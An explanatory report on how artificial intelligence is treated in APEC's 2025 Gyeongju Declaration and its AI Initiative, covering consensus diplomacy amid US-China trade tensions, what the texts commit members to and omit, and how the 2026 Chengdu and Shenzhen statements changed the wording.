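# Artificial intelligence in APEC's 2025 Gyeongju Declaration, and how the United States and China both accepted it

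## What is APEC, and how do its leaders agree on a declaration?

The Gyeongju Declaration is the joint text that the leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 members around the Pacific, adopted on 1 November 2025 at their yearly summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. It covers trade, artificial intelligence (AI) and demographic change, and endorses a separate plan, the APEC AI Initiative, for 2026 to 2030. APEC adopts a text only if no member objects, so either the United States or China could have blocked the declaration. Both accepted it, although the two countries, the leading developers of AI, had spent most of 2025 in a trade conflict. How much we can infer about their views on AI depends on what an APEC declaration is and how officials agree on one.

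### A forum of economies

APEC began in 1989 as an informal dialogue group with twelve members: Australia, Brunei, Canada, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and the United States. China, Hong Kong and Taiwan joined in 1991, Mexico and Papua New Guinea in 1993, Chile in 1994, and Peru, Russia and Vietnam in 1998. According to the Korean Cultural Centre UK's *APEC 2025 KOREA* (2025), the 21 members account for 37% of the world's population, 61.4% of global GDP and 49.1% of global trade.

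APEC calls its members "economies". The official reason, in APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is that they deal with one another "as economic entities". The word also avoids calling every member a country, which would be a diplomatic problem because Hong Kong is part of China, and Beijing claims Taiwan, which takes part under the name Chinese Taipei. Under the hosting guidelines of APEC (2014), organisers should avoid flags, emblems and anthems, because these might imply something about a member's political status. The caption to the Gyeongju group photograph in Reuters' *Asia-Pacific leaders call for shared trade benefits as Apec summit wraps up* (2025) lists China's President Xi Jinping, Hong Kong's Chief Executive John Lee and, for Taiwan, a senior adviser, Lin Hsin-i. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stood in for the American president. On paper, APEC gives equal weight to every member's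 views.

APEC leaders' agreements are non-binding, so a government that ignores an APEC commitment breaks no treaty. In *How we work*, APEC describes itself as the only intergovernmental grouping committed to lowering trade and investment barriers without placing legal obligations on its members. By contrast, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body at the centre of the multilateral trading system, have treaty duties.

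Officials do act on the commitments. After each summit, the outgoing chair writes a "tasking statement" that turns what leaders and ministers want into instructions for the next host. Working groups then run studies, workshops and capacity building (training, advice and shared experience). Members contribute only US$5 million a year in total to the central budget, and anything more ambitious depends on a member volunteering the money.

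### From the chair's draft to the leaders' text

Each calendar year, one member hosts and chairs APEC. The incoming host collects the other members' views, proposes a theme and drafts an agenda. It also names someone to chair the meetings of senior officials, the diplomats and trade officials who coordinate the forum's work. Under the guidelines, these officials meet informally in the December before the host year and then in three full rounds, in February or March, May or June, and August or September. The trade ministers meet straight after the second round. In October or November, the senior officials hold a concluding meeting, followed closely by a meeting of foreign and trade ministers and then the leaders' summit. The host, as chair, drafts the declaration and brokers agreement on it. Officials settle what they can, ministers take up what remains, and the leaders adopt the result.

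The chair's main advantage is that it chooses the subjects. APEC's *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount* (2026) records that China, the 2026 host, used the August round to propose separate outcomes on a region-wide free trade area, connectivity and AI. But a chair cannot keep a subject in the text against an objection, and objections come at every level. By the concluding officials' meeting of 2023, in San Francisco, one committee had failed to reach consensus on its own annual report. According to APEC's *Summary Report* (2023), the senior officials "endorsed" other committees' reports but "noted" an update from this committee's chair, a meaningful distinction in APEC's vocabulary.

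Members can also reach agreement late, as they did at the same meeting. On 12 November 2023, American principles on inclusivity and sustainability in trade policy were still unfinished. Four days later, they were an annex to the leaders' declaration, according to APEC's document archive.

If members can't reach consensus, the host can still publish a chair's statement, which gives the host's own account of what members think. Because the statement doesn't need members' consent, it doesn't commit them to anything.

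### Port Moresby, 2018

In November 2018 the leaders met in Port Moresby, the capital of Papua New Guinea, and failed to agree on a declaration. Reuters reported that they had issued one after every annual meeting since the first in 1993. When asked which members could not agree, Prime Minister Peter O'Neill, who chaired the summit, said, "You know the two big giants in the room."

By then, the United States had put additional tariffs on $250 billion of Chinese goods, and China had retaliated. *Acrimonious Pacific summit underscores China-US tensions* (Associated Press, 2018), citing drafts of the declaration seen by reporters, says the United States wanted strong language against unfair trade practices, which it accused China of, while China wanted the leaders to reaffirm their opposition to protectionism and unilateralism, which it accused the United States of. According to Swire's *Water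 Wars* (2018), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, the talks broke down over one sentence: "We agreed to fight protectionism including all unfair trade practices." China read it as a rebuke of China and refused to sign, and the United States refused to remove it. The other members reportedly supported the wording, but the declaration required consensus, so their support was not enough.

O'Neill gave a somewhat different explanation, that the sticking point was whether the declaration should mention the WTO and its possible reform. APEC's *The Chair's Era Kone Statement* (2018), which he issued five days after the summit, suggests that the two accounts are compatible. In it, O'Neill wrote that most economies had agreed to the text while "a small number" held other views on paragraph 9, about free and fair trade in the region, and paragraphs 16 and 17, about open markets and the WTO. He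 had also softened the language. A draft from before the summit, in People's Army Newspaper's *APEC leaders to warn against protectionism*, warned about "the re-emergence of protectionism", but the word "protectionism" does not appear in the chair's statement.

Alan Bollard, then head of the APEC Secretariat, played the failure down. He said in a statement published by APEC (2018) that members had reached full consensus on almost all of the draft. South China Morning Post's *No resolution, no problem* reports that he told a seminar the differences concerned "some adjectives" on trade. He had an institution to defend, but the dispute did involve only three of the 29 paragraphs. It still prevented the leaders from issuing a declaration, and the foreign and trade ministers also ended up with only a chair's statement.

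### South Korea's year in the chair

South Korea hosted APEC in 2025, twenty years after it last did so, in Busan. The theme was "Building a Sustainable Tomorrow" and the three priorities were "Connect, Innovate, Prosper". Yoon Seong-mee, the ambassador who chaired the senior officials, explained these choices at the start of the year in *Building a Sustainable Tomorrow* (Yoon, 2025). "Connect" covered trade, supply chains and travel, including ways to strengthen a trading system centred on the WTO. Under "Innovate", Yoon proposed talks on the "safe and inclusive use of AI". The United Nations and other bodies were already discussing AI governance (the rules, standards and institutions that direct or limit how people build and use AI), and she thought it was time for APEC to consider the technology from its own perspective. "Prosper" covered falling birth rates and ageing populations.

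When the first round of senior officials' meetings opened in Gyeongju on 24 February 2025, President Yoon Suk Yeol was facing an impeachment trial over his short-lived declaration of martial law. The ambassador said that no delegation raised the matter (Lee, 2025, *APEC preparations not affected by South Korean president's impeachment crisis*). A new president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the summit in the autumn.

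The trade conflict was a bigger threat to the declaration. US President Donald Trump put a 10% duty on Chinese goods on 1 February 2025 and doubled it a month later, citing the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. On 2 April he announced tariffs on most of the world, including a further 34% on China. China responded on 4 April with its own 34% tariff and export curbs on some rare earths, metals needed for magnets, electronics and weapons. By 11 April each side had raised its new tariff to 125%. The 20% fentanyl duty brought the American total to 145%, The Independent reported. Negotiators in Geneva on 10–12 May cut the rates to 30% on Chinese goods and 10% on American ones for 90 days, according to Oman Observer's *Timeline-Trump's trade war with China in 2025* (2025).

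Three days after that truce, the APEC trade ministers met on Jeju island. RTHK's *Apec ministers express concern over trade challenges* (2025) reported that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spent part of the meeting in bilateral talks with members who hoped to soften the tariffs. There had been doubts that the ministers would agree on anything, but all 21 members adopted a joint statement, according to MLex's *APEC trade ministers agree to joint statement despite conflicts over US tariffs* (2025). In the text, which APEC (2025) published on 16 May, the ministers expressed concern about "fundamental challenges" to the global trading system without mentioning American tariffs. They called WTO rules "an integral part" of that system and asked for reform of all the WTO's functions. On AI, they dealt only with trade, favouring AI-enabled customs procedures and encouraging members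 to tell businesses about their AI policies. They committed to little on trade-related AI standards, saying only that they intended "to discuss opportunities for voluntary information exchange". A separate chair's statement covered Ukraine and Gaza, which some delegations had wanted to discuss.

APEC's first meeting of digital and AI ministers opened in Incheon on 4 August. In their statement (APEC, 2025), the ministers called for secure and responsible adoption of digital technologies, including AI, and for a "human-centered approach" to workforce and education policy. They wanted to mitigate risks to safety, trust, reliability and accessibility, and promised to cooperate further on data flows. They also commended "the work underway to develop an APEC AI initiative", which Korea was leading and which was due by the end of the year. So three months before the summit, Washington and Beijing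 had both accepted that there would be such a document, though the statement did not describe its contents.

Relations between the United States and China were fairly calm in August. On 8 August, as part of talks on rare earths, the United States began to license exports to China of Nvidia's H20 AI chip, which it had restricted in April. On 11 August the two governments extended their truce by another 90 days. The calm ended on 9 October, when China added five more rare-earth elements to its export controls, effective 8 November, and tightened its scrutiny of semiconductor users. The next day Trump announced an additional 100% tariff and export controls on "any and all critical software", both from 1 November, the day the leaders would adopt their declaration. The tariff would have taken the American rate to 130%, Fortune (2025) calculated. The dispute also affected South Korea when China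 sanctioned five US-linked units of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean on 14 October. Talks in Malaysia on 25 and 26 October produced the framework of a deal, which Trump and Xi were to settle in South Korea that week.

The senior officials held their concluding meeting in Gyeongju on 27 and 28 October. On the first day, APEC (2025) still described the AI initiative as one that Korea had "proposed".

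### The four Gyeongju documents

The foreign and trade ministers ended their meeting on 30 October without a joint statement, *APEC Ministers Wrap Up Talks without Joint Statement* (Jiji Press, 2025) reported. Negotiations continued overnight up to the day of the summit, and four texts came out on 1 November.

| Document | Issued by | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gyeongju Declaration | Leaders | Main text of the summit |
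| APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030) | Leaders | Separate text with the leaders' endorsement in the declaration |
| APEC Collaborative Framework for Demographic Changes | Leaders | Separate text with the leaders' endorsement in the declaration |
| Joint Ministerial Statement | Foreign and trade ministers | One level below the leaders |

The Korean president's office said that members had reached consensus on all three of the leaders' documents, Asia Business Daily reported. In the declaration (APEC, 2025), the leaders "endorse" the AI initiative and the demographic framework but only "commend the outcomes" of the ministers' meeting as a basis for future cooperation.

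The difference in rank matters most for the WTO. In APEC's *Joint Ministerial Statement* (2025), the ministers recognised the WTO's importance and called its rules "key to facilitating global trade". The leaders' declaration did not mention the WTO, after opposition from the Trump administration, according to Asia Business Daily. Even NCAPEC, an American business association that follows the forum, confused the two texts when it credited the leaders' declaration with growing momentum to update the WTO, a subject only the ministers had addressed.

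## What does the declaration say about AI?

The declaration mentions AI in eight of its 25 paragraphs, and its middle part is titled "Preparing the Region for the Digital and AI Transformation". One of the eight paragraphs only thanks Korea for hosting the digital and AI ministers. The table sets out the other seven (APEC, 2025). The verbs have their own column because they are the best guide to how far members were willing to go in a non-binding document.

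| Paragraph | Subject | Leaders' verbs on AI | What members are to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | State of the region | call for | Cooperate and take "concrete actions" for growth |
| 7 | Trade procedures | recognize, encourage | Share experience of AI adoption and policy, voluntarily |
| 12 | Cultural industries | recognize | Nothing |
| 14 | Digital economy | emphasize | Nothing specific |
| 15 | AI itself | recognize, endorse, call for, encourage | Work towards the goals of the AI Initiative |
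| 19 | Energy | note | Nothing |
| 22 | Health | acknowledge, welcome, call for | Collaborate on wider access to digital health tools |

In paragraph 2, the leaders say that AI and demographic change both "carry profound and long-term implications" for members, without saying whether those implications are good or bad. Almost all their other references to AI are positive. They say it can ease trade procedures (paragraph 7), is "fostering creativity" in the cultural industries (12), and has "innovative potential" in energy (19) and in the diagnosis and treatment of disease (22). Paragraph 14 is the only place where they hint that the public might have doubts. There they stress "strengthening trust and confidence in the digital and AI ecosystem", without saying why anyone might lack that trust.

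In the Japanese foreign ministry's copy of the declaration (APEC, 2025), paragraph 14 ends with a stray line unrelated to AI, "to emerging global challenges and the evolving needs of our economies". The Canadian prime minister's copy (APEC, 2025) does not have the line. The same words close a paragraph on a regional free trade area in the previous year's Machu Picchu Declaration (APEC, 2024), so they are probably left over from a working file.

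### The four sentences of paragraph 15

Paragraph 15 is the only one devoted to AI. It has four sentences, each built on a different verb.

The leaders begin by recognising AI's potential "to fundamentally reshape economies worldwide". They then list five benefits it could bring: innovation, productivity, competitiveness, prosperity and resilience. To "recognize" something in a diplomatic text is to state a shared opinion, which a government can hold without acting on it.

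The leaders adopt something new on AI in only one place in the declaration, where they write, "We hereby endorse the APEC AI Initiative." Their endorsement makes the plan their own, and APEC's committees now have instructions to work on it. The same sentence lists the plan's three goals: "AI transformation" (the declaration's phrase for the spread of AI through an economy), AI skills, and investment in AI infrastructure.

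Next, they "call for continued efforts to enhance security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability". They do not say whose efforts. The word "continued" implies that members are already making them, so a government content with its present policy has no reason to change it.

At the end of that sentence, the leaders want "balanced and human-centered approaches" to their "workforce, education and capacity building policies". They are promising to think of people when they plan schooling and training, not asking developers to build AI in any particular way. The phrase is easy to misread because "human-centered" in AI policy usually describes systems that respect people's rights and remain under human control. APEC (2025) used this broader sense in its press release on the August meeting of digital and AI ministers, which referred to "human-centered approaches to digital transformation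 and artificial intelligence". The statement that the ministers agreed in August already used the narrower sense, so the leaders did not weaken an earlier agreement on this point.

Finally, the leaders "encourage economies to explore collaborative approaches". This is a very weak commitment, because a member could explore an approach and then drop it, and would still have done everything the leaders encouraged. The wording that follows, "the benefits of AI transformation for and meaningful participation by all", is hard to parse and reads like two proposals joined together.

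That last sentence does end with an idea from the host. On the morning of 1 November, President Lee told the other leaders that South Korea would realise a "Global AI Basic Society", in which "all of humanity can equally benefit from technological advancement", according to Financial News' *President Lee* (2025). Paragraph 15 refers to "a society where everyone benefits from technological advancements", but omits the Korean name and the word "equally". The president's office said that the AI Initiative reflected its policy of a "Basic AI Society", Asia Business Daily reported. That is fair for the general idea, since the same phrase about everyone benefiting appears in the initiative.

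### What the AI Initiative contains

The APEC (2025) text of the initiative has six paragraphs, with twelve actions under three goals. It opens with almost the same sentence about AI's potential as paragraph 15.

The first goal is "Advancing Successful AI Transformation within APEC". The leaders encourage each member to review how ready it is for AI and what effect AI is having, so that it can choose its own priorities. They also want members to exchange policies and good practice, and to explore cross-border partnerships between governments and companies, especially small companies. The reviews and the policy exchange are explicitly voluntary. A further action, "Secure and Reliable Adoption", repeats the declaration's sentence on security and trustworthiness nearly word for word, so the plan adds no detail on how members will make AI trustworthy.

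"Building AI Capacities at All Levels" is the longest part, with five actions. Members are to support the use of AI tools in public services and encourage training for the officials who will use them. For the workforce, they are to share information on retraining and help workers "navigate the AI transition", including with access to jobs. This is the nearest the leaders come to acknowledging that AI could put people out of work. For consumers, the plan favours basic digital literacy and public awareness of the "responsible use of AI", which should increase confidence in AI products. That phrase places the responsibility on users. Members are also to encourage projects that draw on local knowledge, culture and languages, which matters in practice to economies whose languages are scarce in AI training data.

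The third goal, "Cultivating an Investment Ecosystem for Resilient AI Infrastructure", covers cloud computing, data centres, power sources and grids. Members are to upgrade digital infrastructure without wasting energy, encourage companies to invest, and look for projects that governments and businesses could finance together. Companies might also use AI to forecast and manage electricity demand. The initiative is more direct about energy than the declaration, and lists power sources and grids among the things that AI development needs. In paragraph 19 of the declaration, the leaders note the "rising demand for electricity" and, several sentences later, AI's potential in the energy sector, but they don't connect the two.

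The AI Initiative has no budget and no numerical targets, such as a number of officials to train or a share of small firms that should be using AI. APEC leaders sometimes set such targets. In the Golden Gate Declaration by APEC (2023), they committed to halving the gender digital divide by 2030.

Two existing APEC bodies, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group, are to review progress at their joint meeting every year, with a final review in 2030. The reviews should cover what members and APEC bodies have been doing, and reports then go to the senior officials' concluding meeting. This keeps AI on APEC's calendar through 2030, whichever member is in the chair. Because there are no targets, however, the reviewers can list workshops and projects but cannot conclude that any member has fallen short.

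Two clauses protect national policy. In paragraph 3 of the initiative, the leaders acknowledge members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies", and in paragraph 6 they promise to respect "flexible implementation approaches". A member can therefore take part in everything the plan proposes without changing its AI laws or accepting that another member's laws are better. That made the plan easy to accept for the United States and China, which are competing over the technology.

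### The Asia-Pacific AI Center

The most concrete item in the initiative is a new South Korean institution. At the end of the action on regional cooperation, the leaders "acknowledge Korea's decision as host economy to establish an Asia-Pacific AI Center", which is meant to promote training and innovation in AI and help members share information. The centre will be "self-funded and independently operated by Korea", so other members don't have to fund it, and the text gives them no role in running it. The leaders also acknowledge "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies", so APEC's recognition is not limited to the Korean centre.

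The leaders only "acknowledge" the offer of a permanent institute, whereas in the demographic framework they "welcome" Korea's offer to host a forum on population policy. The record contains no explanation for the difference. One plausible reason is that a one-off forum, whose details APEC's own committees would discuss, worried members less than a permanent institute under one government's control.

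Asia Business Daily's *From Korea’s Leading Industrial City to the Hub of Asia-Pacific AI Cooperation* describes an event at which the city of Pohang set out its ambition to become a hub for AI cooperation in the region. Google Cloud gave a talk there on "The APEC AI Center as Envisioned by Google", although the centre is Korea's, not APEC's. Pohang's four strategies included "building governance for safe and responsible AI norms", a task absent from the leaders' description of the centre.

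The centre was not yet open a year after Gyeongju. At the next summit, on 19 November 2026, Lee described it as "now being established", according to ChinaTechNews' *Lee outlines Korea's role in APEC cooperation on AI, energy, inclusive growth* (2026).

### AI, trade and demographic change

The leaders issued new plans of their own on only two of the declaration's subjects, AI and demographic change. Structural reform and finance also have new plans, but these had already been endorsed, and the leaders only "welcome" that endorsement.

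The declaration contains no new plan for trade, APEC's original business. In paragraph 4, the leaders agree that "robust trade and investment are vital" to growth and "note the various discussions on the current state and future of global trade". A year earlier, they had promised to work for a "free, open, fair, non-discriminatory" trade environment. In Gyeongju, they acknowledged the importance of one that "promotes resilience and benefits for all", which a government imposing tariffs could also accept, and they left out their usual sentence on the WTO. Paragraph 5 is firmer, saying "We will advance economic integration", including through work on a Free Trade Area of the Asia-Pacific, a long-discussed agreement among APEC's members. Paragraph 15, on AI, never uses "we will". But the verbs alone are not a reliable measure of ambition, because the promise on trade continues an old agenda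 while the softer language on AI introduces a new one.

The treatment of demographic change is much closer to that of AI. In paragraph 18, the leaders describe falling birth rates, ageing populations and faster urbanisation as "fundamental and long-term transformations", and endorse a framework for 2026 to 2030. The APEC (2025) text of the framework has five areas:

- **Resilient systems:** jobs for all generations, lifelong education, sustainable pensions and public finances, and the "silver economy" of products and services for older people.
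- **Human resources:** training for young people, and better recognition of professional qualifications.
- **Health and care:** new technology, affordable services, and the recruitment and training of carers.
- **Economic participation:** childcare, flexible work and support for families.
- **Regional dialogue:** joint research and shared experience, starting with the population forum that Korea offered to host in 2026.

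The framework has the same weaknesses as the AI plan. It is voluntary in practice, and members accept that there is "no one-size-fits-all approach". Its wording is slightly firmer, because economies "will advance" its actions, while they "will work towards" the AI Initiative's goals. But its only scheduled review is the final one in 2030, while the AI plan is due for review every year.

South Korea had its own reasons to link AI and demographic change. It wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and in 2024 it had the lowest birth rate in the world, according to Reuters' *South Korea's Lee hopes to tackle AI and demographic issues at APEC* (2025). A country running short of workers has an obvious interest in machines that can do some of the work. At the summit, Lee said he hoped members would develop "AI-based strategies to address population challenges", according to The Vibes'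 *APEC leaders end summit with adoption of Gyeongju Declaration* (2025).

The adopted texts barely link AI to demographic change. Paragraph 2 mentions both, but describes only the "demographic shifts" as "reshaping labor markets". (The summary by APEC (2025) drops a comma, so AI could be read as reshaping them too.) Paragraph 18 does not mention AI, and the AI Initiative does not mention ageing or birth rates. The demographic framework names AI once, in a list of technologies for health and care that also includes telemedicine, robotics and smart homes. Paragraph 22 of the declaration makes a similar link, as the leaders want "age-responsive" health systems and see a use for AI in them. The closest passage on shrinking workforces is a line in the framework about using "digital technologies to boost labor participation and productivity". The members thus agreed that AI might help to care for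 older people, but did not adopt the larger idea that it might make up for missing workers.

### Was Gyeongju the first?

Several Korean accounts said the summit produced APEC's first agreement on AI. APEC's declarations from the previous two years support some versions of that claim and contradict others.

In San Francisco in 2023, the leaders did not mention AI by name. They wrote about "digital technology" in general, and more cautiously than they later wrote about AI. They wanted to share digital technology's benefits fairly and "mitigate risks", and they welcomed "a continued international discussion on governance for digital technology". The text also mentions "emerging technologies", but only in a list of areas for work on an existing digital roadmap.

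The Machu Picchu Declaration of 2024 has one sentence on AI, in a long paragraph on the digital economy. The leaders "recognize the potential" of AI for innovation, sustainable growth and "transforming various aspects of daily life across our economies". The United States and China both accepted that sentence, since APEC adopted the declaration by consensus. It committed them to nothing. Paragraph 15 of the Gyeongju text begins with the same formula.

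Financial News' *‘Gyeongju Declaration’ Omits Multilateral Free Trade Language* (2025) announced the "First Inclusion of AI and Demographic Issues" in its headline, which is therefore wrong about AI. The headline may be right about demography, as neither of the earlier declarations discusses ageing or birth rates. The article's narrower claim, that the leaders had addressed the AI gap between members for the first time, is easier to defend. The leaders had previously promised to narrow "digital divides" without singling out AI, while one aim of the new initiative is to "bridge gaps in AI capacity".

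Lee's claim that this was the first joint vision on AI in APEC's history also fits the record of those two years, when the leaders endorsed no plan for AI. smartcity.go.kr (2025), a South Korean government site, went further and called the initiative "the first summit-level agreement on AI involving both the United States and China". That is hard to sustain unless it refers only to APEC, because leaders including Trump and Xi had already welcomed a set of non-binding AI principles at the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka.

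## What does the declaration leave out about AI?

On the day the leaders adopted the declaration and the AI Initiative, Reuters (2025) correctly reported that there was "no mention of AI regulations". Words related to "regulate" appear only twice in the declaration, once about barriers that hold back small firms and once about unregulated fishing. They don't appear in the initiative, and neither text contains the word "governance".

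The leaders also don't mention safety tests for AI models. In the declaration, they refer to a "safe haven" for corrupt officials and a "safe and resilient future" in the face of disasters, and the only risk they name is disaster risk. Neither text covers loss of human control, in which people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. Neither covers malicious use, such as fraud or cyberattacks, or military use. The leaders also leave out advanced chips and export controls, although both were part of the dispute between the United States and China that year.

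Privacy is also missing from both texts. In paragraph 12 of the declaration, the leaders affirm "robust intellectual property protections" and, two sentences later, praise AI for fostering creativity. They don't connect the two, although developers train AI models on other people's creative work.

The declaration comes closest to a general statement on risk in paragraph 14, where the leaders see a need to address "challenges in the rapidly evolving digital landscape". The initiative uses the same phrase. A government could count any or none of the missing subjects among these challenges.

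The initiative partly covers workers, energy and "responsible use". But in it, APEC leaders don't address income for people who lose their jobs, and they don't discuss emissions or who should pay if electricity prices rise. They ask users to act responsibly but don't ask the same of the companies that build the models.

### Security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability

Paragraph 15 comes closest to a safety commitment. It calls for efforts to improve these four qualities, each of which could be interpreted broadly.

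"Security" might mean protecting AI systems from hackers, protecting the data in them, or protecting a country from its rivals. The leaders mostly use "secure" in the initiative to describe infrastructure such as communications networks, so the first meaning is the most likely. "Accessibility" concerns who can use AI, and could include price, internet access, language and design for disabled people. It has little to do with safety, since a dangerous system can be cheap and easy to use. "Reliability" might mean that a service stays online or that a model is consistently accurate, but neither would prevent a model from helping fraudsters.

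"Trustworthiness" is the broadest of the four. In AI policy it can cover fairness, privacy, openness about how a system works and responsibility for its mistakes. A government could say it was promoting trustworthiness if it tested models before their release, or if it ran a publicity campaign to reassure the public. The campaign could count because the initiative's section on trust aims at "strengthened consumer confidence in AI applications", and people can be confident in a system that doesn't deserve it.

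The leaders don't define these four words or set any threshold, so the words create no duty that anyone could check. An outsider would need to know who must act, what they must do, by when, and what would count as failure. For example, a promise that every member would publish safety tests of its companies' largest models by 2027 could be checked.

The leaders also left out safety language that the digital and AI ministers had used in their August statement. The leaders' list is nearly the same, but it replaces safety with "security" and omits the reference to risks.

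### Does the silence matter?

The declaration's omission of regulation may be important because both the United States and China accepted the text. Even one non-binding sentence on misuse or testing would have shown that the two rivals shared a concern. Reuters did not say whether the omission was important.

The leaders also named harms on other subjects. They wrote that corruption "erodes public trust" and helps organised crime, and they promised to combat illegal fishing. The Gyeongju texts were a retreat from the San Francisco declaration of 2023, which included language on digital risks and governance.

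Xi made part of this case at the summit, where he said he hoped for cooperation on AI "governance rules", according to the Beijing Municipal Foreign Affairs Office's text of his speech (2025). Others have made it without referring to the declaration. Pichamon Yeophantong, an expert at an APEC workshop in Shenzhen in July 2026, said responsible conduct was "not an extra burden for businesses, but a prerequisite" for the sustainable development of new technologies, according to China Daily's *APEC experts* (2026).

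One can argue, though, that APEC is the wrong place for AI safety, because it is an economic forum with voluntary commitments and other bodies were already working on AI governance. The leaders similarly said the initiative "complements the work of appropriate specialized international organizations". Members also seem to have had other priorities for APEC. They did not take up Xi's proposal for a new AI body but were receptive to a plan for innovation and adoption, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *APEC Declaration Hints at a Changing Indo-Pacific*. For some participants, the pressing problem is access to AI. Tan Khee Giap, a delegate from Singapore, suggested in May 2026 that China should treat AI "as a public good", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Delegates call for AI cooperation, trade resilience at APEC Senior Officials' Meeting* (2026).

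This argument is persuasive on military use and probably on testing, which needs technical expertise that a trade forum has little reason to keep. It is much weaker on export controls, which are a trade matter, and on online fraud, which costs consumers and businesses money. APEC's 2026 texts also count against it, because members agreed to name several of the risks that leaders had left out of the Gyeongju Declaration.

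### Chengdu, July 2026

Under China's chairmanship, the digital and AI ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026, and a High-Level Forum on AI issued a separate statement there the next day. The leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook in place of a leaders' declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. They also adopted a companion statement on technology and employment. The table compares what members agreed on each subject.

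| Subject | Gyeongju leaders, 2025 | Chengdu statements, July 2026 | Shenzhen leaders, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | Absent | "Consider policies that address risks" | Only "responsible approaches" |
| Safety testing of models | Absent | Only "security assurance" for open-source models | Absent |
| Loss of human control | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Deliberate misuse | Absent | Named, for AI | Named, for "digital and emerging technologies" |
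| Data breaches and online scams | Absent | Named | Named |
| Accountability of companies | Absent | Encouraged | Absent |
| Protection of children online | Absent | Exchange of good practice | Absent |
| Military use | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Chips and export controls | Absent | Absent | Only openness about trade measures in general |
| Workers | Retraining, access to jobs | Digital skills, vocational training | Retraining, workers' rights |
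| Energy | Power for AI, AI in energy systems | Investment in energy infrastructure | Power for new technologies, and their use in energy systems |

In the Chengdu Statement by APEC (2026), the ministers acknowledged "risks such as data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI". They were most emphatic about scams, expressing "deep concern" over the threat to people's money and to confidence in the digital economy. They proposed a mild remedy, calling on members to "promote innovation that addresses these risks" and to exchange information. A government could therefore respond by supporting anti-fraud software, without passing a law.

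The ministers also encouraged companies to "enhance accountability" and improve privacy, whereas the leaders had not addressed companies when they wrote about trust in Gyeongju. The ministers wanted members to share good practice on protecting children online. APEC's *Digital Trade, AI and Online Safety in Focus at Asia-Pacific Policy Discussion* reports that officials had also discussed this subject at working level. The ministers used "human-centered" to describe AI products and services, not just schooling and training.

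The forum came closest to regulation. In APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), participants encouraged members "to consider policies that address risks and promote responsible AI adoption". Considering policies is a small step, and the participants had commended "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches" in the previous sentence. But they extended "responsible" from the use of AI to its development. They also wanted AI development that "prioritizes security", and supported open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, provided they have "strong security assurance". This would presumably involve some testing, though the participants did not specify any.

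In one easily checked commitment, members said they would hold policy dialogues on AI at the plenary meetings of the Digital Economy Steering Group, one of the two bodies that review the AI Initiative. These dialogues are to cover innovation, adoption, access and "other emerging issues", which could include safety, though members did not commit to discussing it.

Officials from the United States, China, Brunei, Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia took part in the forum, MLex (2026) reported. APEC (2026) announced it as a discussion of "secure, responsible and inclusive" AI. The agreed statement contains "secure" and "responsible" but not "inclusive", so APEC's press releases are an unreliable guide to what members have accepted.

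### Shenzhen, November 2026

The leaders took up part of the Chengdu list in the Shenzhen Outlook by APEC (2026). They encourage members to address "data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies", recognise the importance of respecting intellectual property when developing these technologies, and promise further cooperation on "data protection and privacy". None of this was in what they had agreed on AI a year earlier.

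The leaders still did not mention chips. On 16 November, two days before the summit opened, the United States tightened restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). In their closest sentence, which is about trade in general, the leaders recognise the importance of "transparency of measures that may affect trade or disrupt supply chains". This asks governments to be open about such measures, not to give them up. The Chinese version in 川观新闻's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) says instead that transparent policy is essential because trade and supply chains could otherwise suffer, which presents secrecy, rather than the measures themselves, as the problem.

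The vocabulary changed as well. In the English paragraphs on innovation, the leaders name AI only in the title of the 2025 initiative, and otherwise write "digital and emerging technologies". They do the same throughout the companion statement by APEC (2026). Several of its phrases come almost unchanged from the AI Initiative, with the longer term in place of "AI":

| AI Initiative, 2025 | Statement on technology and employment, 2026 |
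|---|---|
| "Building AI Capacities at All Levels" | "building digital and emerging technologies capabilities at all levels" |
| "navigate the AI transition" | "navigating the digital and emerging technologies transition" |
| "foundational AI knowledge" | "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" |

The leaders gave no reason for the change in either text. The change is incomplete in Chinese, where the Outlook's clause on misuse still refers to "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", much as the ministers had put it in Chengdu. Under the English wording, a government can meet the request by acting against, say, fraudulent text messages, without doing anything about AI.

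The new texts are stronger on work. In the companion statement, the leaders say "We will protect the rights of workers," which is firmer than anything in the AI Initiative. They also want to use technology to improve working conditions and match people with jobs. According to the Chinese text of the Outlook, they also commit to improving social security systems where appropriate, which could help people who lose their jobs. The Chinese version of the companion statement, APEC's *亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026), goes a little further than the English by saying that better public services safeguard full employment, where the English has "enable employment".

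### Did the companion statement begin as a statement on AI?

China proposed an outcome on AI in August (APEC, 2026) and had produced a draft text by 16 November. The draft encouraged the use of AI in health care, education and energy, and called for safe and trusted development and for action on digital divides, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026), which relays APEC's account. On 17 November, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials, said that members had reached an important consensus on AI. He listed "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI" among the subjects they had discussed.

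Two days later, the leaders adopted the statement on employment, according to Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). They endorsed no separate statement on AI in the Outlook. The adopted text covers health care, education and energy, as China's proposal did, and promises better digital access for all. Together with the phrases from the AI Initiative, this suggests that the adopted statement includes at least part of China's text.

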